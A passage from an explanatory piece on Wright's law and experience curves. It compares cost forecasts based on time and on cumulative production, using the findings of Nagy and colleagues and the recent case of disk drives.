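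The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal had suggested decades earlier. If total production grows exponentially at a rate g, then Q is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's formula becomes

cost ∝ e^(−wgt)

Cost then falls exponentially over time, at a rate of w × g. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the technologies they studied, and that measured costs had fallen at rates close to w × g.

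Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on production differ only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose total production has been doubling every two years, with costs falling 20% per doubling, and then slows to a doubling every four years. Over the next decade, costs would fall by 67% according to the forecast based on time and by 43% according to the one based on production. But the second forecast requires predicting the slowdown in production first, which may be no easier than predicting the cost.

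Averaging the two forecasts would do little to prevent large errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the forecasts' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

Technologies whose production has fallen would be the best test, but Nagy and colleagues had very few of them. Disk drives have since become one. Yearly sales fell by about four-fifths between 2010 and 2023, and prices fell much more slowly than before, as Wright's law would predict if production is counted in drives. But buyers pay for capacity, and each new drive holds far more than an old one. A forecaster who counted terabytes would have seen production grow much faster over the same years and expected prices to fall faster.
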